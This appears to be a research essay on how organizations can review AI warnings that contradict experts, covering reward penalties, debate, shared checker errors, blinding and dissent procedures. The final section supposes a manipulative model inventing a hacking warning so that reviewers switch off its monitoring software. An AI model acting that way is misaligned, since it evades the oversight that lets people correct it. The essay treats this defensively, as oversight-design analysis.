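An organization can use disagreement with experts to decide which outputs people should check, without treating it as evidence in the final verdict. The model's score then depends on what the check finds, whereas a penalty for disagreement lowers the score even if the check finds the output correct.

Even a moderate penalty suppresses uncertain warnings. Suppose a model gains one point for a correct answer and loses half a point whenever it triggers a review. If *q* is the chance that its warning is right, the warning scores *q* − 0.5 on average, and agreeing with the experts scores 1 − *q*. The warning scores better only if *q* is above 75%. With a penalty of a full point, a warning could never score better than agreement.

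A disagreement trigger can penalize dissent even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an organization trains its model on the results of review and counts every unreviewed output as correct. When the experts are wrong, a false answer that agrees with them never reaches a reviewer, so it always earns a full point. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld only 40% of correct warnings, so a correct warning earns 0.4 points on average, and training would favor the false answer. Even if reviewers upheld every correct warning, both answers would earn a full point, and training would not favor the true one.

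Charikar and colleagues use disagreement only as information and do not reward the student for it. They suggest choosing among several weak supervisors by subtracting the student's disagreement with each supervisor from that supervisor's error and picking the supervisor with the smallest result. A large disagreement counts in a supervisor's favor because, under the theorem's conditions, it means the student has avoided many of the supervisor's mistakes.

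To keep a trigger for review from becoming a penalty in training, an organization could record reviewers' verdicts but train only on those that later evidence confirms. The same rule would apply to verdicts on outputs that agreed with the experts. The model would then have fewer examples to learn from, especially in fields where confirmation takes years. An unconfirmed rejection would still stop people from acting on a warning, but it would not teach the model to stop giving similar ones.

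## When the reviewers know less than the model

Once an AI model becomes more accurate than the experts, it is right in most of its disagreements with them. But its reasoning becomes harder to follow, so reviewers get worse at spotting the ones where it is wrong.

The table shows how quickly the standard for reviewers rises. As in the earlier probability formula, the experts are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent of the model's. Whenever a reviewer rejects the model's answer, the organization uses the experts' answer instead. The last column gives the minimum ratio of the share of wrong answers reviewers reject to the share of right answers they reject. Below that ratio, the organization would do better to accept all the model's answers.

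| Model's accuracy | Chance that the model is right in a disagreement | Ratio that reviewers must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 |
| 99% | 92% | 11 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 111 |

In the earlier example with 1,100 outputs, reviewers rejected 95% of the wrong warnings and 60% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Reviewers like these would improve the results of a model that is right 90% of the time but worsen those of one that is right 99% of the time. The table treats all errors as equally bad, so the required ratio would be lower if false alarms do more harm than missed dangers, and higher if they do less.

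Experiments on people working with AI fit this pattern. Recchia and colleagues summarize a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 such experiments. People and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Reviewers who accept too much

The officers who dismissed V's warnings had firm views about Hamas. Reviewers who know little about a subject can make the opposite mistake and accept whatever the model outputs.

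In an early experiment on scalable oversight, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of academic knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that people were answering the questions they already knew the answers to and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

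That strategy can beat the model without anyone judging the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 20% + 0.8 × 75%, or 80%, which is five points better than the model alone. If the model is right 99% of the time, the same strategy gains only 0.2 points. Recchia and colleagues note that this doesn't explain why people also did better than the model on a reading comprehension task, where the people and the model may have had complementary skills.

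They then asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these questions unaided. Each person answered four, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that had answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%.

The participants had some ability to tell good answers from bad. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had first given the wrong one. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a model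 whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

Their main experiment gave reviewers more time. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

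GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Freelancers who received its suggestions scored 73% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who had accepted every GPT-4 answer without research would have scored slightly higher. Yet specialists had judged that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, at least one of its suggestions was likely to steer a nonexpert toward the truth.

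Recchia and colleagues report that the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. An overseer who used reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would have been misled on those questions.

The models in these experiments are old, and the reviewers were not specialists. Recchia and colleagues say their results cover only the simple methods they tested and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

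### When to expect each failure

Confirmation bias can cause both failures, because it favors whatever the reviewer already believes. Unlike a specialist who already doubts a warning, the freelancers had little basis for an opinion about Lojban grammar. But they knew that GPT-4 was usually right, so many probably believed its answer first and then found support for it.

Reviewers are therefore most likely to reject too much when they have firm opinions and little trust in the system. The London arbitrators, who were experienced readers, fit this description. Reviewers are most likely to accept too much when they have no opinion of their own, believe the system knows more than they do, and see its answer before they start work.

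An organization could move from the first failure to the second as its model's reputation improves. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges listened to a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so made more mistakes.

Reviewers who accept too much of a model's output let correct warnings through, but they also let through false alarms and false reassurances, so this failure is less safe than it may seem. If a model wrongly indicates that a danger has passed, reviewers who have come to rely on it may stop looking for the danger.

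### Debate between models

Reviewers who defer to a single model may do better if they also hear the case against its answer. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with 192 people, half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference, but they did clearly better on the questions the model had answered wrongly.

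Debate takes this further by having two AI models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

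Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements. Each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and they wrote each round simultaneously so that neither had the last word. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Across five experiments, they collected 507 human judgments, and each person read only one debate.

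Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and replied to the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. So the judges benefited from hearing both sides, but after the debate they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers treat this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the statistical test did not support a real difference.

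AI judges weaker than the debaters had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. These judges started with far more knowledge than the people and so had less to gain. Even so, the results are a warning to organizations planning to replace human reviewers with a cheaper model.

Combining several human judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, a minority that started with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a minority that started with the wrong answer was to correct it. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In panels of more varied judges, the pattern reversed. A panel drawn from one specialty may therefore talk a correct dissenter out of a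 warning, much as colleagues seem to have softened the Energy Department's dissent over Iraq.

The study has an important limit when applied to unfamiliar dangers. Its true statements were facts that specialists already knew, and debate moved nonspecialist judges toward expert opinion. It is harder to say whether debate can move experts away from a mistake they all share, since the debater defending the warning would need evidence that the experts hadn't already considered and dismissed.

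### Models that look for the source of their disagreement

In a debate, neither model can concede, so the judge has to choose between them however difficult the subject is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026, lets the models change their answers. Each model gives an answer and an argument, then looks for the *crux*, a disputed premise, step or smaller question that explains why the two disagree. After considering the crux, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns, and the judge reads the whole exchange.

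The researchers tested the method on three sets of expert-level questions, with judges that were also AI models. The judges were right 62.1% of the time with the method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. According to the paper's theory, debate might do so badly because a judge who can't follow the arguments can only guess between the two answers, and will be right half the time.

Suppose one model starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. In this invented example, they end up agreeing on the right answer in 55% of cases, agreeing on the wrong one in 15%, and still disagreeing in 30%. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses otherwise will be right in the 55% and in about half of the 30%, or 70% of the time. The improvement over guessing comes entirely from the models, because they persuade each other of the truth more often than of a mistake.

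The researchers call agreement on a wrong answer the *agreement trap*. A model that gave a correct novel warning would fall into this trap if it abandoned the warning before the human judge had to decide. The judge could still read the original argument in the transcript, but would have little reason to question a conclusion that both models now supported.

The method also assumes that the models are honest and generally follow their instructions. The researchers accept that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine both methods to a similar extent. When the models can't agree, the method's most useful output may be the crux of their disagreement, because a reviewer who can't judge a long technical argument may still be able to check one disputed premise.

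### Errors that nobody flags

Agreement between two judges is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second a share *p*₂, both accept:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

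Here *ρ* is the correlation between the checkers' errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, and it rises as the checkers make more of the same mistakes.

The table uses their example of one checker that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%. The middle row adds a correlation of 0.25, about what they measured between the answers of different AI models.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better checker's errors that disagreement exposes |
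|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

Each checker has the same accuracy in all three rows. A disagreement trigger would catch nearly all of the better checker's errors in the first row and none in the last. An overseer who knew only the two error rates could not tell which row applied.

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors among 15 AI models on five sets of true and false claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families, which usually means different developers, reduced the correlation between their errors but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more. The earlier study by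 Gorbett and Jana found that a checker from another family was good at spotting a model's errors. Together, the two results suggest using a checker from a different family but not relying on that difference.

Adding more checkers may help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information.

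They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. An overseer asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of the ten, the overseer can tell that they share those six errors. In the other four, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the overseer detects nothing.

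Experts who share a settled false belief are like the models in those four pairs. Israeli analysts who thought Hamas could not invade would also have denied that it could, so asking them the question both ways would have revealed no contradiction.

The study didn't include human experts, and the correlation between their errors and a model's could be higher or lower than 0.25. It may well be high, because models learn much of what they know from experts' writing, and weak-to-strong experiments show that they can copy a supervisor's mistakes. As a model improves, it may also correct the errors that experts can point out and keep the ones that experts share. A disagreement trigger would then catch a falling share of the model's errors, and a drop in flagged disagreements could mean either that the model had become more accurate or that its remaining mistakes matched the experts'.

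### Claims that people can check without trusting the model

A reviewer who knows less than the model can still accept a claim safely if a reliable check exists. For example, Claude found a quantum attack on structured lattices in 2026, and specialists evaluated it within weeks.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers build encryption on lattice problems that seem too hard for any computer to solve. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make the encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks ignore these patterns and treat structured lattices as no easier to break than unstructured ones. Claude's attack uses the patterns and shows that they make the problem easier for a quantum computer on extremely large lattices of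 a certain kind.

The attack runs in *quasi-polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. Suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. When *n* is 256, the first takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the second takes 2⁶⁴. Doubling *n* raises these to 2⁵¹² and 2⁸¹.

Anthropic published four papers on November 30, one describing the attack and three with results that support the security of lattice cryptography. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so specialists didn't have to trust Claude or follow all of its reasoning to know that the proofs were correct. Martin points out that others still have to confirm that the formal statements in Lean match the claims in the papers. By Anthropic's account, only AI models had made that comparison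 when the papers came out. Human reviewers would still find it a much smaller task than checking the proofs by hand.

Even with a correct proof, people needed specialists, such as those in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to judge whether anyone was in danger. CIRG had received the results on November 16 and issued its assessment two weeks later. It found that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best existing attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current US standards based on structured lattices. Those existing attacks are already far beyond practical reach.

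CIRG's reviewers used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate that it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. But even if that estimate were a trillion times too high, the attack would still be impossible in practice.

The attack's advantage appears as *n*, the size of each structured component, grows, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that the computation the attack requires rises exponentially with a measure of the number of components. The threat to real encryption may depend on whether someone can reduce that computation.

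CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new encryption. Delay would prolong their reliance on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. The group also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organizations to speed up the move, starting with their most important and vulnerable systems.

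The specialists accepted the result but did not treat it as an emergency. They could do this because whether the mathematical claim was true and whether it mattered in practice were separate questions, and they had a reliable way to answer the first. A reviewer who had to decide both at once might have dismissed the mathematics because the alarm seemed exaggerated.

### When the evidence is secret

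Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the public received a warning it could not check about weaknesses in older encryption that AI companies had reported to the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks, which it protects, to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Officials said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but released no attack or proof.

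Outside specialists had to guess what the companies had found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the new guidance's wording with the agency's earlier advice and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Publishing the attack could have helped criminals and hostile governments, so the secrecy may have been justified. But it meant that most people had to decide whether to believe the warning by judging the agencies and companies behind it.

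### Checks by people who can make mistakes

People can check some claims without a computer proof. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can accept a model's claim through a series of small checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model responds. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out.

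One of their examples is multiplying two large matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). Instead of repeating the calculation, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones. If the result is wrong, the two sides will differ at least half the time. A wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten.

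Adding checks catches more false claims, but because reviewers make mistakes, it also gives true claims more chances to be rejected. Suppose a reviewer gets 2% of checks wrong. Going from five checks to ten cuts the share of false claims that pass from under 4% to under 0.2%, but raises the share of true claims rejected from about 10% to about 18%. A more thorough review can therefore suppress more correct warnings even if the reviewers have no bias against them.

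### Warnings about future events

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false and that someone could in principle settle. A warning about a future event usually can't be settled in advance. In September 2023 nobody could have proved that Hamas would invade Israel on October 7, partly because Hamas could still have called off the attack.

Even the lattice case includes a forecast of this kind. CIRG thinks it's reasonable to expect that researchers will soon improve the attack, but doesn't know whether any improvement will make the standards easier to break. Specialists can't answer that question from the Lean proof, and they could reasonably disagree about it.

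Reviewers can still check some of the evidence behind a forecast. Israeli officers could have confirmed that Hamas's battalions were training twice a week and compared the exercises with the captured plan. If the facts had been wrong, V's warning would have been much weaker. But the same facts were also consistent with a group that wanted to be able to invade but had not decided to. A more capable model might judge such intentions better than the analysts, who would have no direct way to confirm its judgment before the event.

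A record of past forecasts can help, but it takes a long time to build. Suppose a model gives each of its warnings a 10% chance of coming true. Even if those estimates are accurate and the events are independent, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten warnings will come true. That chance falls below 5% only with 29 warnings. Reviewers are unlikely to have 29 comparable warnings for a danger that has never occurred, and acting on some of them might have prevented the events that would have shown the model was right.

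## How to build a review that a correct warning can survive

Reviewers who can't tell whether a warning is true can still decide what to do about it. An organization could still have people look first at outputs that contradict the experts, but change the question reviewers answer and the rules they follow. Physicists, hospitals and government agencies have tried some changes like these, with mixed results.

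### Asking whether a precaution is worth taking

A reviewer who has to answer "Is this true?" will tend to reject any warning that seems less than 50% likely. For the question "Is a precaution worth taking?", the threshold is the one described earlier, the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%, so a warning with a 10% chance of being right is enough to justify it. The precaution prevents an average loss of 5 at a cost of 1, even though it will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten.

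To reject this precaution, a reviewer would have to be more than 98% sure that there is no danger. More expensive responses need stronger evidence. If closing a factory costs 30 and prevents the same loss of 50, closing it is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 60% likely to be real. A warning with a 10% chance of being right can therefore justify an inspection but not a closure.

The table shows what happens if an organization takes the cheap precaution for each of 100 warnings.

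| Share of warnings that are right | False alarms per correct warning | Cost of precautions | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 500 | +400 |
| 5% | 19 | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| 2% | 49 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 50 | −50 |

An organization that can pay for only 30 precautions a year should choose the 30 most valuable, so its working threshold may be well above 2%.

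Breast screening programs already act on warnings that are probably wrong. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read independently. The second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had not. Of these women, 82 had cancer, so about 87% of the extra recalls were false alarms.

English hospitals have a similar arrangement for patients who are getting worse. Under Martha's Rule, introduced after the death of Martha Mills, patients, relatives and staff can ask a different team for a rapid review, without having to prove anything first, if they think nobody is responding to their concerns. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls over 19 months. About a third involved a real deterioration, and 19% led to a transfer or a change in treatment.

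Many of these callers were contradicting a standard measure. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from signs such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score triggers a review. From June 2025, staff recorded the earlier score for 2,255 of the calls that concerned a real deterioration. In 81% of them, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those low-score calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. When the score was high enough to trigger a review, 82% of calls did.

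These figures leave out calls that had nothing to do with deterioration, so they can't show how often a caller who contradicts the score is right. Staff might also have noticed that some of the patients were deteriorating even if no one had called. NHS England (2026) says a national evaluation of outcomes and staffing is still to come.

To use the threshold, reviewers also need an estimate of how likely the danger is. The model's own confidence may be a poor guide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, models reported high, medium or low confidence in their answers, which the researchers converted to 75%, 50% and 25%. They averaged the squared difference between this figure and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average was roughly 0.1 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones. Models would get the same averages by reporting high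 confidence 80% of the time and medium confidence 20% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The questions were hard and newer models may do better, but an overseer should test a model's estimates before relying on them.

Reviewers only need to judge whether the chance is above or below the threshold, without estimating it precisely. There seems to be no experiment on whether people who review AI warnings make better decisions when someone asks them about precautions rather than about whether the warning is true.

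### Judging the evidence before learning who said what

Reviewers could assess the evidence and record how likely they think the danger is before they learn what the AI or the experts concluded. This should make it harder for them to check only surprising results for mistakes.

Physicists call a similar practice blind analysis. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example. The physicist Frank Dunnington needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate a property of the electron. He asked a machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only after finishing the rest of the analysis. Until then, he couldn't tell whether his answer matched earlier ones.

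The BABAR collaboration, a group of particle physicists, built blinding into its internal reviews. Colleagues examine an analysis and ask for changes while the result is still hidden, and the group reveals it once they are satisfied with the method. Roodman argues that agreement with earlier measurements gives no real information about whether the analysis was done correctly, so it shouldn't be a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

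Blinding may also have ended a false claim that free quarks had been found. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested it to the group that had reported them, and *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) notes that the group published no further results on them. The same paper warns that a blind analysis usually takes longer.

Not all physicists think this is worthwhile. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that there is little evidence of the bias blinding is meant to prevent, and that large jumps in measured values often coincide with better techniques. Golub also thinks blinding makes it harder to find errors and notice unexpected results. In one experiment, physicists looking for a rare decay of a particle called the pion concentrated on reducing background noise, because an earlier experiment had suggested any signal would be tiny. After hearing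 that another laboratory had seen a signal about a hundred times larger, they looked in the right place and immediately found it, though it had been visible since the first day. Golub counts this against blinding, but the physicists had also trusted an earlier result that was wrong.

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from breast screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,119,191 women in England. At some centers, the software showed the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if that opinion was hidden and 74.7% if it was visible.

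But when the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women with or without blinding. This case most resembles an expert consensus that there is no danger. However, a first reader passes about 95% of women, so a second reader may give a routine "clear" less weight than a reviewer would give a whole field's firm denial.

Overall, blinded centers recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. Blinding doesn't explain all of the difference in recalls, because first readers at those centers also recalled fewer women, and blinding the second reader couldn't have affected them. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a program without arbitration, in which blinded pairs of readers caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded pairs. The blinded pairs also sent more healthy women for biopsies.

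Status seems to matter too. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. The researchers found no harm to patients but didn't count cancers that appeared between screenings. They expect an AI's opinion to influence readers as well.

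Blinding will be hardest when an AI warns of an unfamiliar danger, which is also when it is most needed. Roodman points out that physicists looking for an unknown particle don't know where in the data it might appear, so they can't choose one region to hide. The AI's warning poses the same problem, because the choice of evidence may reveal the conclusion. An organization could ask someone else to assemble the evidence for both sides, but that person might leave out evidence that seems irrelevant if the consensus is right.

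### Checking some answers that nobody disputes

Random checks of outputs that agree with the experts can catch some of the errors that a review triggered by disagreement misses. They guard against the mistake, described in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, of no longer looking for bugs once a result agrees with theory.

In the earlier example with 1,100 outputs, the AI and the experts agreed on 1,000 answers, of which 50 were wrong. If reviewers checked 100 of these 1,000 at random and recognized every error, they would find about five. The chance of finding none would be less than 1%. But these checks would double the work, because reviewers already examine the 100 outputs where the AI and the experts disagree. Reviewers also need evidence that the experts haven't already used, or they will repeat the shared error.

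Random checks are better at measuring common errors than at catching rare ones. The first reader passed about 96,000 of the 99,013 mammograms, and the second reader found 82 cancers among those. Checking a random 1% of them would probably have found one cancer or none. The program found the 82 because a second person read every mammogram, which Ciurescu and colleagues say roughly doubles the reading workload.

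Random checks can also make blinding work better, because reviewers who get a mixture of agreements and disagreements can't assume that every case is a challenge to the experts. This benefit is plausible, but there appears to be no direct test of it on open-ended AI warnings.

### Deadlines and formal dissent

Reviewers can suppress a warning by never deciding on it. A deadline limits this if any warning still unresolved by then goes to someone more senior, with the dissent and the reviewers' reasons attached.

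The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had this trouble with its own staff's objections. Employees can formally dispute a decision before it is final, or file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position. A 2000 audit, *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some cases had gone on for years. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency has cut its target for these opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. In two trials of the process for decisions that aren't yet final, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 historically.

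The agency saved some of this time by freeing staff from other work while they handled a dissent. These figures show that reviews can be faster, but they don't show whether the decisions were as good. A tight deadline could also encourage reviewers to reject whatever they haven't had time to understand.

The agency now ranks dissents by their importance for safety and gives more resources to the important ones. This makes sense if the ranking depends on how much harm would follow if the dissenter were right. If it also depends on how believable the danger seems, a correct warning could be ranked low because of the belief it challenges. The agency also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. This saves effort, but V's second warning about Hamas could have looked like a duplicate even though it contained new evidence.

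Since the early 1970s, US State Department staff have been able to send objections about foreign policy directly to the secretary of state through the Dissent Channel. The U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, promises "serious, high-level review and response". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the department has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to reply.

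People disagree about how much this achieves. The Congressional Research Service concludes from the few messages made public that they "may rarely impact foreign policy". In 1971 the diplomat Archer Blood and his colleagues reported what they called "selective genocide" in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and pressed the secretary of state to reassign Blood to Washington. The Research Service's one example of apparent success is a 1992 message about Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement.

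Berndt and Holzer argue in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that messages sent through the channel often change the timing or details of a policy and influence how officials think later. Holzer helped run the channel and Berndt is a department historian, so they have seen more than outsiders can. But they both worked for the department, and most of the recent messages they rely on are secret. A direct route to senior officials guarantees that someone will receive a dissent, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak.

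The US Food and Drug Administration has another rule worth copying. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reports that officials there who decide against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. If reviewers had to do the same when they rejected a warning, they would leave a record that others could challenge.

### Taking precautions and keeping score

A small precaution reduces the harm that a slow or mistaken review can do. While reviewers investigate, the organization could call in extra staff, save a copy of its data or postpone a decision that it couldn't reverse. It should set a date when someone has to renew the precaution or cancel it.

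Bomber crews took a partial precaution when they started their engines during the false missile alerts, and doctors take one when they recall a woman for another scan. Organizations can therefore act before they know who is right, but these precautions can do harm that is easy to overlook. A rival might mistake a military alert for preparations to attack, and a recalled woman may spend weeks worrying. When reviewers calculate the threshold, they should include this harm and account for the fact that a partial precaution prevents only part of the loss.

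A log of rejected warnings would let an organization find out later how often its reviewers were wrong. Each entry needs to state the danger, a date by which it should appear, the model's estimate of its probability and why the reviewers rejected the warning. Someone could then reopen an entry when new evidence turned up.

An organization can score such a log by checking later outcomes. In a study of breast screening, Cooper and colleagues looked for cancers diagnosed within three years among women whom the readers had not recalled. But they counted women without follow-up data as healthy, which can make rejections look better than they are. An organization should record missing outcomes as unknown.

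Government dissent programs mostly lack this information. Harrison compared more than 400 complaints about the NRC's process with the agency's tracking data and could confirm only that reviews were slow. The data didn't cover the other complaints, such as doubts about the quality or independence of the reviews. The State Department doesn't publish its Dissent Channel messages, so outsiders can't score them either.

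### Not punishing a model for being flagged

People stop raising objections if they expect to suffer for it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2014) reported in its own assessment that 18% of staff worried that filing a differing professional opinion could harm their careers, and another 46% weren't sure. Staff had filed only 28 such opinions since 2004. All nine filers who answered a survey said managers had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. But the agency surveyed only current employees.

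Other evidence was less favorable. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after raising objections. The agency's inspector general confirmed several of these claims. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) cites a 2015 survey in which only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, but the figures come from the agency's own study.

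Penalizing an AI model for being flagged will train it to agree, just as fear for their careers teaches people to agree. A promise not to retaliate wouldn't prevent this, so developers have to change how the model is scored.

Removing the penalty alone could produce a model that warns about everything. One solution is to ask for probabilities and score them by squared error once the outcome is known. Suppose the model's evidence implies a 10% chance of danger. If it reports 10%, its average squared error is 0.09. Reporting zero gives 0.10, and reporting 50% gives 0.25. The model does best by reporting what its evidence supports, whether or not the experts agree. This works only for dangers whose outcomes people eventually learn, and only if precautions don't change those outcomes. There is no direct evidence yet on whether this scoring would preserve correct novel warnings.

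### If a model exploits the low threshold

A manipulative model could invent warnings to get people to take particular precautions. Suppose it reports that hackers have taken over the software that monitors it, and recommends switching the software off. If reviewers ask only whether the precaution takes little effort, they might agree.

Reviewers should also consider what happens if the model engineered the warning to manipulate them. In the earlier example, a warning with a 10% chance of being correct was worth acting on because the precaution prevented an average loss of 5 and caused a loss of only 1. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model is manipulating the reviewers, and that the precaution would then cause a loss of 100. This adds an average loss of 5, so the net benefit of 4 becomes a net loss of 1. Reviewers could instead disconnect the affected computers and ask people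 to inspect the software, which protects against hackers without giving the model more freedom.

It helps to distinguish claims from actions. A model should be free to report that its monitoring software is unsafe, but that doesn't entitle it to switch the software off or choose the response. The State Department treats its dissenters similarly. They can tell the secretary of state that a policy is wrong, but Holzer advises those who lose the argument to be prepared to carry out the policy or choose another path, such as a different assignment or resignation. Claude's constitution likewise lets Claude disagree with experts while asking it to be cautious about acting alone.

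Reviewers should also estimate the loss themselves, because a model could lower the threshold from 2% to 0.02% by claiming a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, and almost any story would then meet it. An organization can protect itself further by deciding in advance which precautions a single unconfirmed warning can trigger. The list should exclude anything that weakens security, gives the model more access or can't be undone.

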